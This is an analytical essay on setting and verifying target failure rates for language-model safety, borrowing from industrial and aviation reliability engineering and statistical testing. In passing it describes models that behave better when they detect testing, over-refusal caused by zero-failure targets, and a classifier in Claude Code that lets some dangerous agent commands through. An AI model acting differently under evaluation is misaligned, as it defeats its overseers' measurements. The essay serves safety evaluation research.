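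"Reasonably practicable" is a legal phrase, which HSE traces to *Edwards v. The National Coal Board*, a case about whether a mine operator had to secure the roof and sides of an underground road. The court held that one must weigh the risk against the measures needed to eliminate it. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, shows how inspectors applied this to chemical plants. An operator had to adopt a sensible safety measure unless its cost was "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. The guidance valued a prevented death at about £1.65 million in 2008 and mentioned a suggested limit on cost of ten times the benefit. On those figures, an operator whose risk was close to unacceptable might have to spend up to £16.5 million to prevent one expected death, while one near the bottom of the tolerable region might have to spend about £1.65 million.

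HSE has a separate limit for disasters. It regards the risk from a single major industrial site as intolerable if an accident killing at least 50 people would be expected there more often than once in 5,000 years.

If "solved" means that a problem no longer needs special attention, the term corresponds to the broadly acceptable region. A developer whose model is in the tolerable region may have good reason to release it, but would still have to keep looking for affordable improvements.

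### Targets for three model failures

The same method gives a target rate for a language model once someone specifies the volumes and the tolerable harm. The volumes below are illustrative assumptions.

Take refusal first. Suppose a service receives 100,000 requests a day for seriously dangerous help, such as making a weapon that could kill many people, and its developer decides to tolerate an average of one harmful answer a year.

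- Demands per year: 100,000 × 365 = 36,500,000
- Target failure rate: 1 / 36,500,000 ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻⁸ per request, or 7.6 nines

One failure a year is only an average, so a developer who wants to be 95% sure of no more than one failure in a given year needs a failure rate of about 1 × 10⁻⁸.

The developer also has to justify allowing one harmful answer a year. Suppose that 1 in 5,000 harmful answers leads to an attack that kills 50 people. One harmful answer a year would then lead to an average of one such attack every 5,000 years, which is HSE's limit for a major industrial installation. HSE doesn't apply that limit directly to anything else, and the 1 in 5,000 is a guess. If the true figure were 1 in 100, the target rate would fall to about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. If ten companies ran similar services and had to stay within the limit together, each would get a tenth of it, as when the Concorde officials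 divided their limit among 100 failure conditions.

A target of 2.7 × 10⁻⁸ per demand is about 365 times stricter than the lowest rate in the SIL 4 band. But one failure a year is 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ failures per hour, which is too frequent even for SIL 1. One failure a year is a lenient limit by industrial standards, and the target per request is extreme only because there are so many requests. The developer can therefore reduce how much depends on the function, as Lundteigen's engineers do. If access controls cut the dangerous requests to 100 a day, the target would become 2.7 × 10⁻⁵, inside the SIL 4 band. Other safeguards could also catch some of the model's failures. Zhao argues that the requirement for a model used as a component has to follow from the requirement for the whole system, including its safeguards and means of recovery.

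For sycophancy toward a user in crisis, HSE's limits on individual risk fit better. Suppose that someone with suicidal thoughts has 50 conversations a year in which agreement would be dangerous, for instance because the user insists that the family would be better off without them. Suppose also that 1 in 1,000 sycophantic conversations contributes to a death. With a failure rate of p per conversation,

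annual risk to the user = 50 × p × 1/1,000 = p/20

The risk reaches HSE's limit for the public, 1 in 10,000, when p is 2 × 10⁻³. It falls to the broadly acceptable level, 1 in 1,000,000, when p is 2 × 10⁻⁵. If a million users were in this position, the model would contribute to about 100 deaths a year at the higher rate and one at the lower. HSE warns that a low average risk to each person can still add up to an unacceptable total, so the lower rate is the more plausible target.

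Current models seem to be far from rates like these with vulnerable users. *CAREBench* (2026), a benchmark of risks to children, reports failure rates from 2.3% for Claude Fable 5 to 58.0% for GPT-5.4. All seven models tested gave unacceptable answers to three of its prompts, including one about emotional dependency. Even the lowest failure rate is more than 1,000 times the crisis target, though a benchmark doesn't measure the failure rate in real conversations, and *CAREBench* covers more than sycophancy.

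Trivial flattery, such as calling an ordinary question brilliant, needs hardly any limit. It isn't a sycophancy failure under a definition that counts only changed conclusions. A company that still wanted a limit might assume that a user gets ten answers a day and doesn't mind one empty compliment every two days, which would allow flattery in 1 in 20 answers.

| Failure | Tolerated harm | Target failure rate | Nines |
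|---|---|---|---|
| Seriously dangerous help | One harmful answer a year across the service | 2.7 × 10⁻⁸ per request | 7.6 |
| Sycophancy toward a user in crisis | Annual risk of death of 1 in 1,000,000 per user | 2 × 10⁻⁵ per conversation | 4.7 |
| Trivial flattering remark | One every two days per user | 5 × 10⁻² per answer | 1.3 |

The strictest target is almost two million times lower than the loosest. A single target would not work even for sycophancy alone. A rate of 1 in 1,000 would be 50 times too high for sycophancy toward users in crisis and 50 times lower than necessary for empty compliments.

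These derivations solve the formula for expected failures to get the failure rate. Broadwater calls that formula a first-order approximation, which leaves out correlated failures and attackers. Deriving a rate as low as 2.7 × 10⁻⁸ also doesn't mean that any test could verify it.

### Rival standards

The FAA and HSE both accept that some risk will remain and set a tolerable rate. Others would judge AI systems by a different standard.

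The strictest standard is zero failures, and the forum post *AI demands unprecedented reliability* comes close to it. The post predicts that people will depend on AI more than on any earlier technology and will find that dependence hard to undo, as Ireland did with the potato before the blight. It therefore calls for reliability "stricter than any level of reliability our past technologies have achieved", but doesn't give a number. It argues that an AI system will eventually meet every kind of situation, so a method that works in most of them is sure to fail at some point. It considers even a perfect record necessary but not sufficient.

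One commenter on the post noted that operators of computer servers typically aim for about five nines, and another thought that getting an AI system even to two nines was extremely hard. A third pointed out that some nuclear reactors have a specially shaped floor that spreads out molten fuel if every cooling system has failed. This commenter argued that designers should likewise assume that containment of a dangerous AI will eventually fail and prepare a simple fallback. This seems a better response to the author's worry than demanding zero failures, because it reduces the harm from failures that nobody foresaw.

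A target of zero failures can make a model refuse people who need its help. For example, a nurse at a poison hotline might ask what dose of a common drug is lethal, but a few people who ask the same question intend to hurt someone. A model that can't tell them apart can guarantee zero harmful answers only by refusing them all, including a nurse who is trying to help a poisoned child in an ambulance.

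A target rate has to hold for the worst-affected group as well as on average, because the average can be tolerable while some people face much more risk. In the late 1990s, the risk of death from gas in Britain averaged 1 in 1,510,000 a year across the whole population, which is in the broadly acceptable region. But some landlords skipped cheap safety checks and exposed their tenants, often young people, to much more risk, so HSE stepped up enforcement despite the low average. Harm from sycophancy could also be concentrated in one group. If users in crisis faced an average annual risk of 1 in 1,000,000, but all of it fell on the 1% who were teenagers, each teenager would face a risk of 1 in 10,000, the limit of what HSE tolerates.

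Another standard is that the model must do no worse than a competent person. Anthropic used a weaker version for Claude Code, its programming agent. Previously, users approved the agent's actions one at a time by default. In auto mode, a classifier reviews the actions instead and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes months of testing whether auto mode was "as safe or safer than an average user clicking through prompts".

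In the main experiment, 1,053 paid testers approved or rejected commands during a coding session, including one that was clearly dangerous. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. They were not working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful. But Anthropic reports that real users approve 97% of permission requests, so they probably also approve many without checking them carefully.

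The software developer Simon Willison accepted that auto mode is better than constant approval requests, but pointed out that it still let 11% of the dangerous commands through (Willison, 2026). Auto mode is much better than the average user at catching these commands and stops 89% of them, which is slightly less than one nine of reliability. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

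The comparison also depends on how many commands the agent runs. In the experiment, auto mode let through about an eighth as many dangerous commands as the testers did. Anthropic promotes auto mode partly because agents can work longer without interruption. If an agent ran eight times as many commands as a result, and the same share were dangerous, about as many dangerous commands would get through as before.

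Human performance is also an inconsistent standard because it varies widely between tasks. A commenter on *AI demands unprecedented reliability* estimates that human drivers crash about once in 100,000 miles while passing several hazards per mile, which is around six nines of reliability per hazard. The testers in Anthropic's experiment managed 0.06 nines per dangerous command.

Even a competent person's failure rate is too high for a model that faces far more attempts to misuse it than the person would. Suppose a careful chemist would be tricked into giving dangerous help once in 1,000 attempts. Hardly anyone tries to trick a given chemist, so this failure rate does little harm. A model with the same rate that faced 100,000 attempts a day would give about 100 harmful answers a day.

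The most permissive standard requires only that a model add no harm beyond what people could already do with help from other sources. OpenAI's test for help with wrongdoing comes close to this, as does Anthropic's leniency about software vulnerabilities that other models can already find. The standard avoids penalizing a model for repeating information available in any library.

A standard that counts only the harm a model adds to what is already available gives a bad result for a suicidal teenager who could find people encouraging suicide on an internet forum. A model that did the same would add nothing new, but it would be speaking directly to someone who had confided in it. The standard can also loosen over time. Once one careless company's model gives out a dangerous method, every other company can argue that its own model adds no harm by doing the same.

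These standards conflict less when a company uses them for different decisions. Added harm is useful for deciding which answers count as dangerous, but not for judging how a model treats a vulnerable person. A tolerable rate then limits how often failures may happen. Comparing a model with people is useful when it takes over a task at roughly the volume people handled. A company can replace the zero-failure standard with the FAA's rule that no single failure may lead to a catastrophe.

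### Where the comparison with engineering strains

The arithmetic of severity and exposure applies to any system, including a language model. But the engineering targets also rely on knowledge that AI developers mostly lack.

Engineers usually know exactly what a device should do. *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, a forum post by a physicist who spent several years at an engineering firm, gives the example of a sensor that must report a measurement at fixed intervals, within stated limits of error. The post responds to Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who had called for detailed specifications of AI behavior with acceptable error tolerances. It argues that nobody could write such a specification for a future AI that founds and runs a company, because much of the AI's value would come from doing things nobody had thought of.

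One commenter replied that engineers could achieve high reliability on narrow tasks, such as making a single model response resist certain kinds of hack 99.99% of the time. The author compared this to testing a car only on a dry indoor track, when it might fail as soon as someone drove it fast in cold rain. For today's chatbots, the commenter's approach seems workable for refusal, since a company can list the kinds of help it never wants to give. It is harder to apply to sycophancy, because researchers still disagree about which behaviors count.

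Engineers also understand how their devices fail. In a worked example from The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024), a shutoff valve has 1.5 dangerous undetected failures per million hours, a figure from an industry database. Engineers can combine such figures to predict how reliable a whole protection system will be before they build it. No one can calculate a refusal rate from a model's weights in this way, so developers have to measure it.

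The same example shows how much a system's reliability depends on whether its faults are independent. The system has two valve assemblies, and either can shut off the flow alone. The calculation assumes that 10% of an assembly's failures have a cause that disables both at once. By the Association's formula, these shared failures account for about 90% of the pair's total failure probability. Copies of a language model are much more alike than two valves because they all have the same weights, so a prompt that defeats one copy will tend to defeat the others.

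Conventional software is a closer match, because its copies also share their faults, and Bishop argues that engineers shouldn't treat its failure rate as fixed. Once a fault causes a failure, the manufacturer can remove it from every copy. If the fleet stays grounded during each repair attempt, the expected number of accidents over its lifetime is at most

number of dangerous faults × chance that a failure causes an accident / chance that a repair attempt succeeds

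In Bishop's example, there is one dangerous fault, each failure has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an accident, and each repair attempt has a 10% chance of success. The expected number of accidents is then at most 0.01. A well-tested flight control program could plausibly have only one dangerous fault left, but a language model may fail on many different prompts. With 1,000 such faults and the same chances, the bound would be ten expected accidents.

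Finally, the aviation and industrial targets concern accidental failures, whereas a model also faces attackers who search for its weaknesses. Some engineers do design for opponents, as in missile guidance, but those targets don't. The refusal target of 2.7 × 10⁻⁸ also assumes that one failure doesn't make the next more likely. An attacker who reuses one working prompt could cause as many failures in an afternoon as the target allows in a thousand years.

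## How many tests it takes to support a claimed rate

A developer who claims a lower failure rate needs more tests to support the claim. The calculation is simplest when the model passes every test.

### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails on a share p of harmful requests. The chance that it gets through n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were large, a clean run would take a lot of luck, so testers usually rule out every value of p that would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. The largest value they can't rule out satisfies

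(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

According to the rule of three, after n independent tests without a failure, a tester can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Kaur traces the rule to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. AdvBench, a benchmark, has 520 harmful prompts, so a run without failures supports the claim that the failure rate is below about 0.6%, but it can't support a lower figure at the same confidence.

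| Nines | Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed with no failures | Tests needed with one failure | Time for a clean run at 10 tests a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 5 minutes |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 50 minutes |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 470,000 | 8 hours |
| 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 4.7 million | 3.5 days |
| 7 | 1 in 10,000,000 | 30 million | 47 million | 5 weeks |
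| 8 | 1 in 100,000,000 | 300 million | 470 million | 11 months |
| 9 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 3 billion | 4.7 billion | 9.5 years |

A model has to fail much less often than the limit allows to have a good chance of passing the clean-run test. A model that fails at exactly the limit passes only 5% of the time. One that fails a tenth as often passes 74% of the time, and a developer who wants a 95% chance of passing needs a model that fails almost 60 times less often than the limit.

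The targets derived earlier for three model failures need very different numbers of tests. The limit of 1 in 20 on trivial flattery needs about 60 clean answers. The limit of 2 × 10⁻⁵ on sycophancy toward users in crisis needs 150,000 clean conversations. The limit of 2.7 × 10⁻⁸ for seriously dangerous requests allows one failure a year in a service that receives 36.5 million such requests a year, and it needs about 110 million clean tests. That is three years' worth of the service's dangerous requests. A service of any size that tolerates one failure a year would also need three years' worth, because the rule of three requires three times as many tests as there are demands per tolerated failure.

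Running 110 million tests is expensive but feasible. It would take about four months at ten tests a second and cost $1.1 million at one cent per answer. Writing 110 million different harmful requests and grading the answers correctly is much harder.

Clean runs are also weak evidence of improvement. Safety reports often claim that a new version halved some failure rate. Suppose a developer says the rate fell from 0.1% to 0.05%. A clean run on 520 prompts has a 59% chance of happening at the old rate and a 77% chance at the new one, so it barely distinguishes the two. By Kaur's formula, a clean run would have to include about 6,000 tests to be 20 times as likely at the new rate as at the old one. Kaur also calculates that if the old rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 clean tests can't double the odds in favor of the halved rate.

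### The limits engineers found in 1993

Butler and Finelli applied this arithmetic to flight software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered a system whose probability of failing in a ten-hour mission may be no more than 10⁻⁹. At that rate, the average time to failure is 10¹⁰ hours, so testing a single copy would take an average of 1,141,550 years to produce one failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take an average of 114 years, and one failure is too few for a decent estimate.

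Engineers had hoped to get around this by fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement. Butler and Finelli, at NASA, tried this with data from an experiment on six programs. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 98% to 0.08% as the experimenters removed the first bugs. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required level after 23 fixes. But the bugs that cause the most failures tend to show up first, so each successive bug takes longer to find, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

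Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for systems that rarely have to act, because a test can present demands much faster than they arrive in service. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure drops from more than a million years in service to 16 days in testing. They set this case aside because flight software handles ten or more inputs a second. A language model is closer to the exception, since a tester can send it harmful requests much faster than any one user would, and on many machines at once.

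Cars don't have this advantage on the road. Human drivers in the United States cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, calculates that self-driving cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show that their rate is no higher. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2015.

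Measuring a rate takes far more testing than showing that it is below a limit. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating the death rate to within 20% requires observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the rate for human drivers. The same calculation applies to language models. Three thousand tests without a failure can show that a failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, but measuring a rate of 1 in 1,000 to within 20% takes about 96,000 tests.

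According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at SIL 4 but acknowledges that very high reliability is difficult to demonstrate this way.

### What a clean record predicts

In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked how likely a system is to run for a further time t without failing if it has already run for a time t₀ without failing. This question is closer to what a user wants to know.

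They answered with Bayesian inference, which starts from a prior (a statement of how plausible each failure rate seems before testing) and updates it on the results. Let λ be the unknown number of failures per hour, and suppose the prior is flat, so that every value of λ counts equally. A system with rate λ survives t₀ hours with probability e^(−λt₀). After a clean run, the plausibility of each λ is therefore proportional to e^(−λt₀), and scaling it so that the total is one gives t₀e^(−λt₀). Averaging the chance of surviving another t hours over all values of λ gives

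chance of surviving a further t = ∫ t₀e^(−λt₀) × e^(−λt) dλ = t₀/(t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000 and about a 9% chance of lasting another 10,000. For an even chance of lasting another billion hours, it would need to have already run for a billion hours without a failure. The formula is practically the same for requests as for hours. For a 95% chance of getting through a year of 36.5 million dangerous requests without a failure, the model would first need to pass 19 times that many tests, or almost 700 million, without a failure.

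Other evidence could help if it justified a more favorable prior. Littlewood and Strigini considered the track record of the developer's methods. If those methods succeeded in n projects out of n, and the assessor knew nothing else, the chance that they succeed again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). A company whose last five models all met their target could claim an 86% chance for the sixth, provided the sixth is similar to the others. In another of their examples, an assessor who wants a median time to failure of a million hours, but can test for only a thousand, has to more or less believe in the million hours before testing starts.

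The flat prior has its own weakness, because it includes precise beliefs that nobody holds. Researchers have since developed conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only the few beliefs he can justify, and a calculation finds the prior that fits those beliefs and gives the most pessimistic prediction. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, compare the two approaches. Under a flat prior, 4,602 clean demands are enough for a 99% chance of handling the next 46 without failure. When they kept only that prior's probabilities that the failure rate was below 1 in 1,000,000, between that and 1 in 10,000, or above 1 in 10,000, the same claim required 46,861 clean demands. Across the variants they tried, the requirement ranged from about 39,000 to 52,000.

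The worst-case prior puts its weight on failure rates low enough for the model to pass the test but high enough for it to fail soon afterwards. The assessor hasn't given a reason to exclude this prior, even though it may seem paranoid.

Failures during testing raise the requirement further. After one failure, supporting the same claim takes 9,229 demands in total with the flat prior and between 52,000 and 63,000 with the conservative method. If the assessor's beliefs about low failure rates are too vague, no number of later successes is enough. Salako and Muhammad also repeat a warning from earlier work that keeping the failure in the count and assuming the fix changed nothing is more cautious than fixing the fault, discarding the old results and starting again. A developer who trains a model on the prompts it failed and then reports a clean second run is taking the less cautious approach.

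An assessor may have years of design analysis to support his prior for a nuclear shutdown system. He has less evidence to support a prior for a language model, so he has to rely more on tests.

### Correlated tests

All of these formulas assume independent tests. Test sets for language models often break this assumption because they contain groups of similar items, such as one prompt sent many times or one request in many phrasings. If the tests come in groups of m and r is the correlation between results in the same group, n tests are worth only

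effective n = n/(1 + (m − 1)r)

Broadwater's stress test used 90 prompts with 100 answers each, or 9,000 answers per model. Had a model passed all of them, the rule of three would suggest a failure rate below 0.03%. With a correlation of 0.5 the 9,000 answers would be worth about 178 independent tests, and the limit would be 1.7%. (The formula is exact for the precision of an average and only a guide for clean runs.)

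Larsen's repeated tests showed that one answer to a prompt usually predicts the rest. The majority of three answers matched the majority of 20 for 95% of prompts. Larsen recommends at least three answers per prompt, which seems a sensible compromise. If the 9,000 answers were spread over 3,000 prompts, with the same correlation of 0.5, they would be equivalent to 4,500 independent tests instead of 178.

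A clean run contains no information about r, because a tester can't see whether failures cluster without observing any. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) analyzed an assessor who is nearly sure that the tests are independent but allows a 5% chance that the results are positively correlated. The assessor's conservative confidence in the system at first rises with each clean test, almost as fast as under independence, but then peaks and falls toward zero.

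The reason is that test outcomes may depend on one another. In the extreme case, every test repeats the outcome of the first, and a system that fails on 1 in 1,000 demands has a 99.9% chance of a clean run of any length. The longer the clean run, the more plausible this explanation becomes compared with the alternative that the system is merely quite good. Salako and Zhao suggest that such dependence could arise because the tests are too easy or because whoever checks the results is missing failures.

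Language models add a third problem. If a model behaves better because it recognizes that it is being tested, then all its test results depend on that recognition. Kaur argues that this limits the total information tests can provide, no matter how many are run.

### Unrepresentative tests

Littlewood and Strigini warned that test cases have to be statistically representative of real use, and that engineers had no way to test a program in one environment and calculate its reliability in another. A gap in the test set can matter more than the number of tests. Suppose that 99% of the harmful requests a service receives are in languages its developer tested, and the model never fails on them. The other 1% are in languages nobody tested, and there it fails one time in ten. The true failure rate is 0.01 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. Three million tests without a failure in the tested languages would suggest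 a rate below 1 in 1,000,000, and another three million would move the estimate even further below the true rate.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) found that small changes in the wording of a harmful request, made without trying to trick the model, sometimes changed the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A benchmark with one phrasing per request could easily miss a phrasing that makes a harmful answer much more likely.

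### Grader error

Suppose a model's true failure rate is 0.01%, and the grader catches every failure but raises a false alarm on 0.5% of good answers. Out of 1,000,000 answers:

- real failures flagged: 100
- good answers flagged: 999,900 × 0.005 ≈ 5,000
- reported failure rate: 5,100/1,000,000 = 0.51%

The reported rate is 51 times the true one, and 98% of the flags are mistakes. A model that never failed would still have a reported rate of 0.50%. If the developer made the real model ten times safer, its reported rate would fall from 0.51% to 0.501%, which is too small a change to notice.

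Subtracting the false alarms works only if the tester knows the false-alarm rate very precisely. Estimating it to within 0.01 percentage points, a margin as large as the failure rate, would take about 1.9 million good answers with trustworthy labels. Having people review the 5,100 flagged answers and keep the 100 real failures takes much less work.

Some developers must already have better grading than this. Kim and colleagues cite a violation rate of 0.0559% for GPT-5.2 Thinking on OpenAI's internal safety tests. That rate includes any false alarms, so the grading can't have wrongly flagged much more than 0.056% of the good answers. But such a test stops being informative at roughly this rate, because a reader who doesn't know the grading's error rate can't tell whether the model has three nines of reliability or five.

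Reviewing flagged answers doesn't uncover failures the grader missed. If a grader catches a share s of failures, a clean run of n tests supports an upper limit on the failure rate of 3/(s × n) instead of 3/n. The least sensitive chat model in Gao's comparison of jailbreak graders found 6% of the harmful answers, so a tester who relied on it would need 50,000 clean tests instead of 3,000 to claim three nines. If a grader always misses one kind of harm, running more tests with that grader won't reveal it.

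Littlewood and Strigini came to a similar view when they returned to their subject two decades later in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). They accept that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible, but they now doubt whether the test setup and the judgment of right and wrong answers can be trusted. They also object to readers who credit them with a fixed limit, such as 10⁻⁴ failures per demand, because what anyone can show depends on the system, the evidence and the budget.

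### Estimating small rates with fewer tests

A test can contain too many hard cases on purpose, as long as the tester knows how much to discount them. Statisticians call this importance sampling. Kim and colleagues used it on the clustered errors they had found in school mathematics problems. Their method works like this:

1. Take a word problem and turn its names and numbers into blanks, which gives about 100,000 versions.
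2. Draw versions at random, run the model on them and note which ones it gets wrong.
3. Draw again, favoring the names and numbers that appeared in the failures. Repeat this for ten rounds.
4. Estimate the failure rate from the resulting sample, giving each failure a weight equal to its probability under the original, even mix divided by its probability under the new one.

Suppose a certain number is 35 in 1% of versions, and a model fails 5% of the time on those versions and never on others. Its true failure rate is 0.01 × 0.05, or 0.05%. After the search, half of all draws contain the number 35, so 1,000 draws produce about 500 such versions and 25 failures. Weighting each failure by 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 gives an estimate of 25 × 0.02/1,000, which is again 0.05%. Ordinary sampling would need about 50,000 draws to produce 25 failures.

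The researchers tried this on three fairly small models: Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gpt-oss-20b and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The largest saving was 156-fold, for Gemini on one problem. On every other problem the saving was at most about 17-fold, and often between one and eight. The method counted a failure only when a majority vote over several answers was wrong, which filters out random slips and leaves the systematic ones, but chatbot users normally get a single answer. Gemini's 156-fold saving came from votes of 16 answers, and with votes of 4 the saving on that problem was nearly nothing.

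The paper's title refers to five nines, but the estimates it highlights are between about three and four. The abstract also describes the gap between three and five nines as an order of magnitude, when it is a factor of 100. The tests used mathematics problems with known answers and a defined list of blanks to fill in, and nobody has such a list for the ways to ask for help with a crime.

Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to safety behaviors. They estimated how often a model's random variation would produce a harmful answer to a fixed request. To see more failures, they sampled from an altered version of the model that misbehaves more often, then weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to write it. On small open models, this method matched the estimates from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate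 rates of around 1 in 10,000. The method also worked for made-up facts and sycophancy. It needs access to the model's internals, so outsiders can't use it on a closed model.

They also showed why such low rates matter. Without a jailbreak, Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.6% of 313 harmful requests harmfully when it gave its most predictable answer to each. When they drew 10,000 answers per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one that the automatic grader judged harmful. Some of this may be grader error, since a false alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 would flag 63% of requests at least once. But only 17.9% of requests were flagged at least once for another model, Olmo 3 7B, so the grader's false alarm rate can't be that high for every model.

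An estimated rate for one request doesn't give the rate in real use, although Angell and colleagues use such estimates to forecast failures on new requests.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains that the weights can also go wrong. If the altered model rarely produces some kind of failure that the original does produce, most samples won't include it and the estimate will be too low, while the occasional sample that does will get an enormous weight. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model and keep shifting effort toward half-written answers that look likely to end in a failure.

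Searching for bad inputs, as Kim and colleagues do, has a different weakness, because nothing guides the search until it finds a first failure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that for the rarest events, input searches often find no trigger, and the estimate drops to zero. That zero is less informative than a run of n ordinary random tests with no failures, which at least gives an upper limit of 3/n on the failure rate.

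## Predicting failures in real use from a small set of tests

A model can pass every test and still fail in its first week of use, because users send it far more requests than the testers did. If it fails on 1 in 10,000 harmful requests, a test of 1,000 will probably turn up no failures, but a million from users should produce about 100.

Real requests also differ in kind from test requests. Zhao compares two purposes of testing to driving lessons and the driving exam. An instructor makes the learner repeat the hardest maneuvers to find weaknesses, whereas an examiner wants to know how the learner will drive day to day. Like the lessons, most safety benchmarks concentrate on hard cases that expose faults, so their failure rates are a poor guide to how often those faults will occur in use.

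### Extrapolating from the riskiest test requests

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied only the difference in volume between testing and real use. They asked whether a few hundred test requests that had produced no failures could predict the worst result from tens of thousands of similar requests.

Each request has an elicitation probability, the chance that one answer to it shows the unwanted behavior. If a tester tries two requests once each, one with a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the other 1 in a billion, both will probably pass, but an answer to the first is a million times more likely to show the behavior. The method uses these differences, which a single try per request usually misses.

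1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of every test request.
2. Convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, note the share of test requests that score at least as high, written as 1 in n.
4. Fit a straight line to these ten points: ln(1/n) = a × score + b.
5. Extend the line to a larger n, such as 100,000, and convert the score back to a probability. The result is a forecast for the riskiest of 100,000 requests.

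Extreme value theory gives a reason to expect a straight line. Engineers use this branch of statistics to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three standard patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, whose upper tail is straight on this scale.

A straight line has a simple meaning in nines. Each time the number of requests grows tenfold, the model's reliability on the riskiest one, counted in nines, shrinks by the same factor. In this invented example, the factor is two thirds:

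| Number of requests | Elicitation probability of the riskiest | Nines | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 6 | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 4 | Test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | 2.7 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | 1.8 | Forecast |

A tester who sampled one answer to each of the 1,000 requests would almost certainly have seen no failures. Yet the riskiest of 100,000 requests would produce a harmful answer about one time in 60.

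Measuring a probability of 1 in 1,000,000 by sampling would take millions of answers to a single request. Jones and colleagues mostly avoided this by picking one harmful sentence and calculating, from the model's internal probabilities, how likely the model was to write it. This takes little compute, but it leaves out every other wording of the same content, and outsiders often can't see those probabilities. Angell and colleagues used importance sampling, which covers any harmful answer but also needs access to the model's internals.

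### How far off the forecasts were

In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests for instructions about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used small samples of these requests to forecast how risky the riskiest request would be in much larger samples. When they used 900 requests to make a forecast for 90,000, it was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the sample sizes they tried, forecasts were that close 72% of the time.

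The forecasts were too low 34% of the time. This is the more dangerous error because it gives developers false confidence. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, produced forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

The average error across all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If 72% of the forecasts were off by less than one order of magnitude, the rest must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of more than 3,000. A developer with a single forecast can't tell whether it is one of the bad ones. Since the line depends on ten points, a few unusual requests in the test can change its slope a lot.

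In a smaller and more realistic check, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each request and counted an answer as a success if it contained a key term from the instructions. They correctly predicted whether the riskiest request would succeed more than half the time in 75% of cases.

All of these results assume that test requests and real requests come from the same source. That was true by design in the experiments, where one model wrote both sets from the same prompt. It wouldn't be true if users found new uses for the model after release, or if attackers changed their requests in response to refusals. The models also date from 2024, and the paper doesn't show that the tails of current models follow the same line.

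### Repeated tries and small rewordings

Users who rely on a model every day need it to work every time, and a score based on single tries can hide how often it fails. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam. The 544 questions form 136 families of four near-identical versions. Each model answered each question six times, and the researchers calculated the chance that 16 answers, four to each question in a family, would all be right.

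Suppose a model answers a question six times and gets it right five times, so its single-try score is 83%. Of the 15 ways to choose four of those six answers, five include only right answers. The chance that four answers chosen at random are all right is therefore 33%.

| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
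| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try and averaged 86% when all 16 tries had to succeed. If their failures had been independent, they would have passed all 16 tries on only about 60% of the families, so the failures must cluster on certain questions. Across all the models, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and half from questions that it sometimes got right.

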